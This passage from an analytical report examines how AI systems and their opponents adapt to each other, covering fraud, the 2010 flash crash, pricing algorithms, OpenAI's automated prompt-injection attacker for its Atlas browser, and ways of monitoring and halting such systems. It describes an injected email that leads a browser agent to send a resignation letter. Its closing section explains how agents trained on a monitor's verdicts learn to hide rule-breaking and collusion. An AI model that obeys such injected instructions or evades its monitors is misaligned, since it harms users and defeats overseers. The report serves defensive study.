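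- If thieves are becoming more skilled, recent fraud should do better than older fraud against stored copies of both old and later models. Banks could run this cross-time test on their own records, though they would have to include failed attempts.
- If thieves are moving to weaker targets, attempts should fall where defences have improved and rise elsewhere soon afterwards. Evidence that the same groups had switched would be stronger still.
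- If something holds the loss rate constant, it should return to about the same level after very different changes in defence. Two stable years can't show this.

Public statistics mostly count successful fraud, so they can't provide the first test and provide only part of the second.

### What is known about attackers' use of AI

Many claims about AI and fraud come from companies that sell protection. In a foreword to UK Finance's report, the vendors BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin write that criminals use AI to personalise scams and use deepfakes to open accounts. BioCatch's data from nine British institutions show a 62% rise in scam attempts in 2025, but not how many of those attempts involved AI. Frontier Economics also expects AI to have increased fraud, but says it can't quantify the effect.

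The share of APP cases that begin online fell from 78% in 2022 to 66% in 2025. Part of the fall is because the share of cases with no known origin rose from 1% to 11%, but there is no sign of an increase in the online share. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* links AI to the fact that two-thirds of cases begin online, an explanation that would suggest the share had risen.

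UK Finance classifies fraud by what happened, not by the tools the criminals used, so its figures offer only indirect evidence:

- Cloned voices could help thieves get through telephone banking checks. Losses from telephone banking fraud fell by 53% in 2025, to a record low of £7.9 million. UK Finance credits voice-recognition software and falling use of the service. Cloned voices could also deceive victims directly, but losses from scammers posing as police or bank staff were the lowest since 2020.
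- Synthetic identities combine real and invented details to create a person who doesn't exist. The nearest category is card accounts opened with stolen or fake documents, where cases fell by 13%. However, that category covers accounts in someone else's name. An invented person can't complain to the bank, which may record the loss as an unpaid debt instead.
- Automated card testing means trying large numbers of stolen or guessed card details to see which ones work. Remote purchase cases rose by 13% in 2025 while losses rose by only 3%, as one might expect if testing had increased. But UK Finance's account of stolen passcodes could also explain this, and an ordinary script can test cards without any AI.

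None of this shows that attackers gain little from AI. If AI mainly makes each attempt cheaper, attempts should rise and the average loss per case should fall. British card fraud fits this pattern between 2023 and 2025, when cases rose by 40% and total losses by 8%. To find out whether AI was responsible, banks could have specialists examine a random sample of fraud attempts, including failed ones, for AI-generated voices, documents and messages. They could then compare how often attempts with and without AI got past the same checks.

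## AI systems already adapting to each other in live use

Fraud statistics rarely show what software the criminals used. In some other markets and services, researchers know or can infer that both sides use automated systems. That alone does not show mutual adaptation, because two programs can react to each other without either learning anything, or improve at the same time for unrelated reasons.

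### The flash crash of May 2010

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, then recovered most of it almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated, and their findings are in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account at length.

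At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The company used a program that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts at first, then started reselling them. As trading volume rose, the fund's program sold faster, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

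Much of that volume was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official finding that high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

The fund's own selling could make its program sell faster. Suppose traders resell each contract k times within the minute. Each contract the fund sells then adds 1 + k to the volume, so its program sells 0.09(1 + k) more contracts in the next minute. If k is above about ten, each sale leads to more than one further sale, which breaks the equivalent of Richardson's stability condition. If k is lower, the selling settles at a steady rate.

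By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The exchange then automatically paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. Some individual shares kept falling, and more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier.

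The programs reacted to each other within seconds, but there is no sign that they learned. Kirilenko and colleagues studied every account that traded the main E-mini contract that day and on the three days before. High-frequency traders' purchases and sales followed price changes in the same way during the crash as before it. The pattern changed for slower traders who also bought and resold within the day. The data end on the day of the crash, so the study can't show whether firms rewrote their programs afterwards.

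The selling program's exact role is also disputed. Kirilenko and colleagues mention a claim by Nanex, a market data company, that the fund never placed orders that would execute immediately, but they also mention a later study that found half of its sell orders were of this kind. Hammond and colleagues note that more recent research concluded high-frequency trading contributed to the crash but didn't cause it. The crash is therefore good evidence that fixed programs can destabilise a market together, but it isn't an example of escalation or of collapse in learning.

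### Pricing software at petrol stations

Pricing software may be a case where both sides did learn. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2021), Assad, Clark and colleagues studied prices at every petrol station in Germany from 2016 to 2018. They didn't know which stations used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures had their sharpest change within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations met this test, mostly in mid-2017, when the software became widely available.

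The most informative comparison is between postcodes with exactly two stations. If only one station adopted the software, average profit margins didn't change. If both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or about 38%. An earlier version of the study put the increase at 28%, so the size of the increase is less certain than its direction. The published version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), extends the finding to markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted.

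Margins showed no significant change at stations without local competitors. Those stations should have benefited too if the software raised margins through better forecasts of demand or wholesale prices. Well-managed stations might be more likely to buy the software. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from how many stations of the same brand had adopted.

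Margins didn't start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted. Stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting their own prices, but their response to price increases didn't change similarly.

Suppose two fuel stations each sell 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents per litre, and so earn €500 each. One cuts its price by a cent per litre and attracts half of the other's customers. It earns €675 that day if the rival takes a day to respond, but only about €450 if the rival matches the cut within minutes. Price cuts therefore stop being worthwhile once both stations can respond quickly.

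Matching every price cut doesn't require learning, because a programmer could have written that rule from the start. The best evidence of learning is the year's delay, which Assad and colleagues compare with simulations in which pricing algorithms took a long time to learn to punish price cuts. But software companies or station managers could also have changed the settings during that year, and the price data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. Assad and colleagues also cite a model in which competing algorithms raise prices without collusion.

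If the software did learn, the result resembles a mediocre stable state, in which competition is weak and neither station gains by competing harder. It is mediocre only for drivers, and it is possible because both stations earn more when prices are high. A spammer and a spam filter have no such shared interest, so the fuel market is a poor guide to how attackers and defenders behave.

### OpenAI's attacker and its browser agent

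OpenAI deliberately trains on an opponent's behaviour to protect ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an AI agent that can click and type for the user. The main threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page for the agent to read. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a repeating process:

1. A language model acts as the attacker and drafts a malicious instruction.
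2. A simulator shows how the browser agent would respond, including the agent's reasoning. The attacker can revise its draft and try again several times.
3. Reinforcement learning updates the attacker according to whether its final attempt succeeds.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the best attacks, giving priority to those that still work. It also uses them to improve monitoring and other safeguards.
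5. When OpenAI sees outsiders using a new tactic, it can add that tactic to the process.

In one demonstration, an attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the resignation letter instead.

The first four steps are co-training, because OpenAI owns both systems. The fifth brings in real opponents. By December 2025 OpenAI had given all Atlas users an agent trained this way. The post gives no schedule for later updates and no success rates. Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether successful attacks had measurably fallen.

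It is harder to tell whether outside attackers are adapting to OpenAI's defences. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) noted that the most effective real attacks increasingly resembled social engineering, the manipulation con artists use on people. Attackers may have switched because simple commands stopped working. But the same trend would appear if they kept sending the same mixture of attacks and OpenAI blocked the simple ones, since the attacks that still succeeded would be the more manipulative ones. OpenAI would also need to count failed attacks to tell these explanations apart.

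Researchers at the security company LayerX later tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas, into bypassing their safeguards, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. The attack shows that weaknesses remained, but not whether they had become harder to find. OpenAI could run a cross-time test by trying LayerX's attack on older versions of the agent and older attacks on the current one.

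OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and thinks prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". An agent may meet malicious instructions in any email, document or web page, which makes firm guarantees difficult. Fortune (2025) reports that Brave, another browser company, has also warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable. OpenAI still hopes to make attacks more difficult and costly, partly because its own attacker has access to reasoning that outsiders can't see. It predicts a long contest, which doesn't imply runaway growth. The experiments in Go also give reason for caution, since newly trained attackers beat a defender that had already been through nine rounds of training.

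### AI-assisted intrusions in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents. The attackers combined software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The most prominent of these testing tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission.

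The NCSC judged that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". The tools also didn't give attackers any capability that a typical attacker would otherwise lack. This matches the agency's annual review. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals.

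Lower costs alone can produce many more attacks. In a hypothetical example, a tailored attack has a 1% chance of earning $5,000, so it brings in $50 on average. It would lose money if it took $500 of skilled labour, but it would be profitable if an AI agent could do it for $5, even if the agent succeeded only 0.2% of the time. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about cost and scale, and adds that AI agents could make it worthwhile to attack obscure systems that criminals used to ignore. It is a position paper and assumes an attacker who wants money and is limited mainly by the supply of human labour.

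Defenders have also become faster. In Martin (2026), *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, NCSC head Richard Horne points out that large technology companies now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The project that maintains Linux, a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in the previous month. In early November, experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

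An AI agent can adjust to a particular network during an attack, for example by trying another route when the first fails. Defenders respond over days or months by fixing weaknesses. But the NCSC's findings can be explained without either side training on the other's behaviour, because attackers can adopt better tools made by others.

### Separating opponents from better models

The same difficulty applies to sudden gains in capability. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the institute hadn't planted a flaw for them to find. The institute wrote in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models succeeded in every completed run, while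 the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

This is strong evidence of greater capability, because the network works like a fixed reference panel. But the network had no active defenders, and the improvement came with new general-purpose models, so the result isn't evidence that defenders' progress drove attackers' progress. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) likewise links the changed risk to progress in frontier AI models.

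If attackers and defenders improve mainly because general models get better, both should improve at around the same time, and the models should also get better at unrelated tasks. Attackers who rely on open models should improve when those models catch up, whatever defenders have done. If the two sides improve mainly by adapting to each other, an attacker's gains should follow changes in the defence, even when no new model has come out.

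A researcher could partly separate the two by combining old and new models with old and new tactics, and testing every combination on the same networks. The table gives invented success rates, in per cent:

| | Last year's tactics | This year's tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 20 | 25 |
| This year's model | 60 | 65 |

Here the new model adds 40 percentage points and the new tactics add five. Defenders may not have caused even that five-point gain, because attackers might have found the tactics without pressure from them.

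Better evidence would come from training two copies of the same attacker for equally long, one against a defender that keeps learning and the other against a frozen defender. If the first copy did better on networks that neither had seen, the adapting opponent would probably be the reason. In live use, researchers could look at organisations that introduce a new defence on different dates and check whether attackers change tactics first against the early adopters. To show runaway growth, researchers would also need to find that each side's adaptation kept causing gains in the other over several rounds, without those gains slowing down.

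General models are partly involved in the contest, however. OpenAI expects its automated attacker to improve as the underlying models do, and it used a later attacker, GPT-Red, to train GPT-5.6. Some of a general model's gains may therefore come from training against an attacker, but in the table they would count as the model's own. Only the developer could measure those gains, by training a comparable model without the attacker's examples.

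### Warnings about larger populations of agents

Evidence from today's systems may not be a good guide to a world with many more AI agents. Hammond and colleagues describe two ways problems could grow.

The first is selection pressure, which determines which behaviours persist. Training applies this pressure directly, and so do users and developers when they replace agents that perform badly. If agents succeed by doing better than others, selection could favour aggression or deception. Developers already use competition between agents in self-play, but Hammond and colleagues fear that its effects could "run rampant" between deployed agents and produce abilities nobody intended.

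In simulations, agents playing hide-and-seek learned to use tools, and in another simulation an agent learned to manipulate others through a shared communication channel. But the outcome of competition may depend heavily on which model is competing. In one experiment, language models played a cooperation game over several generations and could inherit successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time throughout, while GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini agents were often below 60%.

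The second concern is destabilising dynamics. These include feedback loops, cycles, abrupt shifts after a small change in conditions, and chaos, in which tiny initial differences lead to very different outcomes. Adaptation can also undermine rules that work well for people. Some auctions are designed so that bidders do best by bidding what an item is worth to them. Hammond and colleagues cite research showing that automated bidders in such auctions may never settle on these bids.

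Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare and that they knew of no case of chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. Their best-known real example, the flash crash, involved fast reactions rather than learning. It supports their concern about speed, but not the claim that deployed agents will drive each other to develop new abilities.

A language model can also adapt without retraining, by changing its behaviour in response to what it reads during a task. Two agents could therefore adapt to each other within a single conversation, but this adaptation can't build up over many conversations unless they store what they learned.

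*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, finds that AI agents are beginning to interact across organisations, sometimes with unknown agents on the open internet. It also notes that agents work best in fields such as programming, where software can check results and errors appear quickly, and struggle in fields such as law, where an expert has to check the results. Mutual adaptation may therefore appear first in contests with quick, clear results, such as computer intrusion, where the attacker usually learns at once whether an attempt has worked.

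## Where monitoring can detect trouble and intervene

A company whose AI system adapts to an opponent repeats five steps. It observes what the opponent does, collects examples, trains on them, releases a new version, and puts that version back in contact with the opponent. Trouble can start at any step, and different people can act on it:

| Step | Useful measurements | Possible changes | Who can act |
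|---|---|---|---|
| Observing the opponent | How often its tactics change, including in failed attempts | What the company records, and how much feedback the opponent gets | The company, or a platform that carries both sides' traffic |
| Collecting data | Share of examples that pass an independent check; variety of tactics | The training gate; the archive of old examples | The company |
| Training | Panel score; gap between reward and checked accuracy | Size of updates; return to an earlier version | The company, or the developer of the model it uses |
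| Release | Results against old opponents, outside opponents and newly trained attackers | Timing; how many users get the new version first | The company, or a shared testing body |
| Contact | Losses; speed of attempts; many accounts acting at once | Delays, limits, halts and cut-offs | The company, platforms, banks and regulators |

The company controls its own loop, but it can affect the opponent's loop only where the two interact. A mail provider can't change how a spammer trains a text generator, but it can make each attempt less informative, for example by sending back fewer of the error codes that the Storm network collected. Honest senders then lose the same codes and take longer to fix a faulty mailing.

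An AI developer may have more power over an attacker than the victim does, because it can close the attacker's account if the attacker rents its model. Nobody can do this to an attacker who runs an open model on their own computers.

### What each measure can miss

A fixed reference panel gives the most direct evidence of escalation, but it goes out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that books reservations. It passes its tests in a market with a few other booking agents, but six months later dozens are competing for the same slots with new tactics. Its panel score could stay perfect while its real results get worse. They recommend updating such tests regularly and checking whether the agent's behaviour has drifted from its earlier baseline. Whoever replaces a panel should run the old and new ones side by side for a few updates, because otherwise nobody can tell a change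 in the agent from a change in the test.

Large panels are also slow to run. Kumar and colleagues needed 317 simulations of up to 80,000 steps each to score one Core War program. Their simple statistical model for predicting the score from source code alone explained about 46% of the variation. That is good enough for choosing which versions to test first, but it can't replace the test.

Counting three-way cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, doesn't require an outside panel. If every version plays every other and there are no draws, the count is

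cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ w(w − 1)/2

where n is the number of versions and w is the number of opponents that each version beats. The left-hand term counts all possible sets of three, and the sum removes those in which one version beats both of the others. Five versions with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 wins give 10 − (6 + 3 + 1) = 0 cycles. Five versions with two wins each give 10 − 5 = 5.

The number of three-version cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fell by 77% when the Core War programs trained against more past champions. This count needs repeated matches to be reliable, because if every version is equally good and chance decides each match, a quarter of all sets of three will be cycles on average. It also works only if all the versions can play each other. A spam filter can't play another filter, so the shortest cycle in spam has four members, in which generator 1 beats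 filter 1, filter 1 beats generator 2, generator 2 beats filter 2, and filter 2 beats generator 1.

A best-response test measures how badly the current version of a system could lose. The tester freezes that version, trains a new opponent solely to beat it, and compares the opponent's score with its score at equilibrium. In the game where a spammer chooses between messages with and without links, suppose the filter concentrates on links 70% of the time. A spammer who notices this can send only messages without links and get 70% of the messages through, compared with 50% at equilibrium. The filter is therefore exploitable by 20 percentage points, even if the current spammer hasn't noticed.

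In practice such a test gives only a lower limit, because a better attacker may exist, as the ninth round of the Go experiment showed. The test also takes a lot of computing, since finding attacks in that experiment took far more than training the defences.

The gap between training reward and checked accuracy can give an earlier warning, as it did in the leaky-gate experiment by Pu and colleagues. However, it can't give a warning when the reward comes from the correct answers, because the two numbers are then identical. Training can still collapse in that case, as it did on Python without a gate. The gap also grew less in the artificial language than in Python during the same kind of collapse, so a warning threshold that suits one task may be too high for another.

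Changes in diversity are the hardest to interpret. The Core War programs became more alike as they got stronger, whereas the problem-writing models stalled while common measures of variety stayed flat. A drop in diversity is a good reason to check the other measures, but it is not enough on its own to justify stopping training.

The delay between a change in the opponent's tactics and the first release that responds to it is a more useful measure than the time between updates, though the latter is easy to record. For a bank, that delay includes the wait for fraud labels. Version dates also don't show how much each update changed. In Cartlidge and Bullock's regular rock-paper-scissors runs, cycles generally became shorter when mutation or selection became stronger, so a side that changes more at each update may return to its old tactics after fewer updates.

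### Six updates with the same win rate

In an invented example, a mail company trains a spam generator and a filter against each other and updates both once a week. An AI judge decides whether each generated message is really spam. The generator scores a win when a message gets past the filter and the judge accepts it as spam. The company also makes three checks that never feed into training:

- It runs the filter on a panel of 1,000 real spam messages, with the filter set to block no more than one legitimate message in 1,000.
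- It runs the generator against an old, frozen filter, and staff count only the messages that they agree are spam.
- Staff read 100 of the generator's wins and count the false ones, meaning messages that aren't really spam.

| Update | Generator's win rate (%) | Panel spam the filter blocks (%) | Generator's spam that passes the frozen filter (%) | False wins per 100 | Reward gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
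| 1 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 50 | 68 | 37 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 50 | 74 | 43 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 50 | 78 | 46 | 18 | 9 |
| 5 | 50 | 79 | 45 | 34 | 17 |
| 6 | 50 | 71 | 36 | 56 | 28 |

The reward gap is the reported win rate minus the real one. At update 4, the reported win rate is 50%, but 18% of those wins are false, so the real win rate is 41% and the gap is 9 points.

Up to update 3, this is escalation, because both sides improve against fixed opponents. At update 4, both are still improving, but the generator has learned to exploit an error in the judge, which labels oddly worded newsletters as spam. The generator produces more of them, and the filter spends more of its training on blocking newsletters. By update 6, both sides have become worse at handling real spam, which is the start of collapse.

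An alarm on the win rate would never fire. Suppose the company sets a second alarm for when staff find more than 10 false wins in 100, and a third for when either panel score falls more than three points below its best. The false-win alarm fires at update 4 and the panel alarm at update 6. The false-win alarm therefore gives the company two extra weeks to repair the judge, before the filter has lost any measured ability. A tighter limit on the panel alarm wouldn't help much, because chance alone can easily move a score based on 1,000 messages by a point or more.

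False alarms limit how sensitive the false-win check can be. Suppose about five wins in 100 are false when training is healthy, and a problem as large as the one at update 4 starts once every 100 updates. Over 1,000 updates, the alarm will catch nearly all of the ten real problems as soon as they start, but will also fire about 11 times by chance. If every alarm stops training for a week at a cost of £10,000, the false ones cost about £110,000.

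Lowering the limit from 10 false wins to 7 would increase the false alarms to about 127 and their cost to £1.27 million, but the company would catch only one more problem at this early stage for about every 5,000 updates. A better option is for staff to read another 100 wins before anyone stops training. Both samples would exceed the limit of 10 by chance only once in several thousand healthy updates, though the company would miss about 4% of real problems in the first week.

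### Changes before release

An archive of past opponents is the remedy for forgetting with the best experimental support. Its main drawback is the computing it requires. If every new version plays every stored one, 100 versions require 4,950 pairings and 1,000 versions require 499,500. Testing against a small random sample takes less computing but can miss an old tactic that few stored opponents use. A mail provider would also have to keep customers' reported messages for longer, which increases the harm from a data leak.

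The Python experiments strongly support using a training gate, but the gate may have to be stricter than work on fixed datasets suggests. A gate can be scored by taking the share of valid problems it admits and subtracting the share of invalid problems it admits. A perfect gate scores 1, and one that admits problems at random scores 0. Pu and colleagues cite a theory for fixed sets of problems in which learning becomes harmful only when a score of this kind falls below 0. In their own experiment, accuracy on the main task had already collapsed at 0.6. They attribute the difference to bad problems leading the model to write more bad problems.

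Strictness also has drawbacks. The gated model eventually ran out of useful new problems, and Pu and colleagues suggest bringing in problems from outside instead of loosening the gate. A mail provider that waits for three independent reports before it trusts a spam label will learn from fewer false reports but respond later to new spam.

Mathematical models support slowing or staggering updates, but there is little evidence from deployed systems. In the game f = xy, smaller steps reduce the outward drift. But steps a tenth of the size also make each circuit take ten times as long, so each side stays exposed to the same tactic for longer. Hammond and colleagues propose that regulators of the most important systems could control whether updates happen at the same time, or limit how many agents interact, perhaps with a charge that rises with traffic. Criminals wouldn't comply with such rules,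 so a bank that updated less often while thieves kept changing tactics would lose more money.

Testing against other parties' systems before release could expose weaknesses that training partners never exploit, like those that new attackers found in the final Go defender. Hammond and colleagues add that many results on whether learning systems reach stable behavior assume that the systems all learn in a similar way, which is unrealistic when they have separate owners.

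Reid and colleagues therefore recommend shared test environments in which several companies enter their agents. A company without access to one can build stand-ins for the other side, including copies of its own agent, but the test's accuracy then depends on how well the company has guessed what the other side's agents are like. Joint tests have the drawback that each company reveals something about its system to possible rivals. An agent may also behave differently in a test than in real use. To check for this, testers can repeat the same task, telling the agent in some runs that it is under evaluation and in others that nobody is monitoring it. One example is enough to prove that an agent has a dangerous ability, but passing any number of tests does not rule it out.

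### Automatic halts

Stock exchanges have used automatic trading halts, known as circuit breakers, for decades. The United States introduced them after the crash of 1987, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. Today a large enough fall in the market stops trading on all US stock exchanges for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic.

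The main worry is the "magnet effect", in which the approach of a trading halt makes the halt more likely. Investors who fear being unable to sell during the halt may rush to sell before it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a mathematical model in which volatility rises sharply as the market nears the threshold, and their data supported the model's predictions.

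Studies of the March 2020 halts disagree about how markets behave as a halt approaches. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, published by the exchanges' own industry association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, and that afterwards returns stabilised on average and trading became cheaper. But the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the 7% trigger. It also quoted the New York Stock Exchange as reporting that the market stayed near that level for most of the rest of the day on three of the four days with halts. On the fourth, 16 March, the market later fell almost twice as far.

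The benefits may also take time to appear. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices both rose immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, especially purchases of the shares that had fallen most, and the study concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market.

Market-wide circuit breakers halted stock trading in China on 4 and 7 January 2016. Wang, Kim and colleagues found in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment, and contributed to volatility and speculation.

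Four American halts during one crisis are a small sample, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without them. A faster fall near the threshold could be a magnet effect or just more bad news. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, describe circuit breakers as poorly understood and too little studied. The evidence suggests that halts can help but badly designed ones can make matters worse.

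For AI agents that share a platform, Reid and colleagues suggest a graduated response that starts by limiting how quickly agents can act and ends by pausing everyone. They would keep the triggers secret so that agents can't exploit them. Secrecy should also weaken the magnet effect, since nobody can rush to act before an unknown threshold. But agents that go through many halts could learn roughly where the threshold is, and honest users would find it harder to plan. Another option is a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, which slows feedback loops without stopping trade.

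A trading halt works partly because it stops buyers and sellers together. If a mail provider stops updating its filter, it stops only its own side and gives the spammer time. A bank can stop the thief's side by holding a suspicious payment, although this also delays some genuine payments. Halts are also better suited to fast reactions than to learning. The five-second pause in May 2010 was enough to interrupt a feedback loop between trading programs, but systems that had learned a harmful strategy could resume it after any pause, so their owners would have to restore an earlier version.

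### Shared warnings and scarce resources

Companies could respond sooner if they learned about attacks on other companies. Public databases of AI incidents mostly record harms that have already become news, according to Reid and colleagues, and companies have reputational reasons to keep other failures quiet. The missing cases include subtle failures that companies discover internally, which could be the most useful early warnings.

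In a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, 13 banks worked together on fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. The trial shows that such cooperation is possible, but measuring how much fraud it prevents would require a controlled comparison. Sharing also carries a risk, because a criminal who obtains the patterns learns which tactics to avoid.

Intervening at a choke point can hurt attackers whatever tactics they use, as spam shops' dependence on a few banks suggested. Verified identity might serve as a choke point for AI agents, but identities are currently easy to obtain. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million agents, and security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind them. An agent that a platform blocks may soon return under another name.

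Reid and colleagues suggest tying every agent to a verified owner, so that a platform could recognise and block all of an owner's agents together. The technical standards exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues verified identities, and people who run their own agents have no obvious place to get one. Requiring them would reduce privacy and add a barrier for honest newcomers. The issuer would also become an attractive target, since anyone who broke into it could create trusted identities at will.

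### When nobody sees both sides

A cross-time test needs past versions of both systems, but when the systems have separate owners, each owner has only its own. A shared body could keep frozen copies from both sides and run the matches without showing either owner the other's system. This is more realistic for companies that compete legally, such as makers of pricing software, than for spam filtering, because spammers would never contribute copies. The collection would also be valuable to thieves.

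The framework that Reid and colleagues published in August 2026 for agents that interact across organisations describes who can act in three settings:

- If one organisation governs all the agents, it can measure and change everything itself.
- If several organisations have a common agreement, as in an online marketplace, the agreement can require joint tests and incident reports. The marketplace can also monitor all the agents together, for example for prices that move in step, and suspend those involved.
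- On the open internet, nobody has authority over all the agents. Each organisation can restrict its own agents and treat unknown ones as untrusted, but wider monitoring depends on volunteers.

Mail providers and spammers are in the third setting, where the options are weakest. Even cooperative companies would have trouble stopping a failure that spreads across several platforms. Reid and colleagues found no organisation that coordinates halts between platforms, and say it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business. Stock exchanges have solved much of this problem, but they resumed trading at significantly different times after the March 2020 halts, according to the same study that found higher volatility after reopening.

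The framework is a non-binding analysis, but current law covers parts of the problem. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out adversarial testing and report serious incidents to the authorities. These duties give regulators information about each provider's own model, but they don't require two companies to test how their systems adapt to each other. Liability rules can cover more than one company, as the British refund rule did with the payment companies at both ends of a scam. Reid and colleagues don't analyze legal questions, but they note that many existing regimes rest on general principles that nobody has fully worked out for AI agents.

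A regulator would also need different documentation. Hammond and colleagues point out that the usual kind describes a model that has finished training. For systems that keep learning, they recommend newer kinds that track how the systems and the connections between them change.

### When the monitor becomes an opponent

When a developer trains a system on a monitor's verdicts, the system can learn to evade the monitor as it would any other opponent. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 100 out of 10,000 tasks, a monitor catches 80 of these violations, and the developer trains the agent with a penalty for each one caught. Training can reduce the penalties either by making the agent follow the rule or by shifting its violations into forms that the monitor misses. Afterwards, the agent might break the rule in 60 out of 10,000 tasks, with the monitor catching only five. Detected violations would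 have fallen by 94% but actual violations by only 40%, and the share that the monitor catches would have dropped from 80% to about 8%.

Google reported in October 2026 that a model became less open about its shortcuts after a training penalty accidentally reached its written reasoning. Reid and colleagues similarly warn that monitoring agents' messages can reveal open price-fixing agreements, but training the agents to avoid detection in those messages could push them towards coordination that is harder to see.

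Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of the reward doesn't completely remove the pressure to evade detection. If a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one with the fewest alarms, that choice also favours versions whose violations the monitor misses. The effect should be weaker than in training, because the developer selects once from 20 versions instead of making thousands of small adjustments. A second monitor that plays no part in training or in choosing versions would help reveal this effect, as would human checks on a random sample of tasks, including tasks that raised no alarm. Both cost money, and the second monitor loses its independence once developers start choosing versions by its results.

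The response to an alarm therefore matters as much as the alarm. In the example with six updates, the company should repair the judge that mistook newsletters for spam. If it instead penalised the generator for every false win staff found, the generator could learn to write harmless messages that staff also mistake for spam. The measured reward gap would then shrink while the filter kept getting worse.
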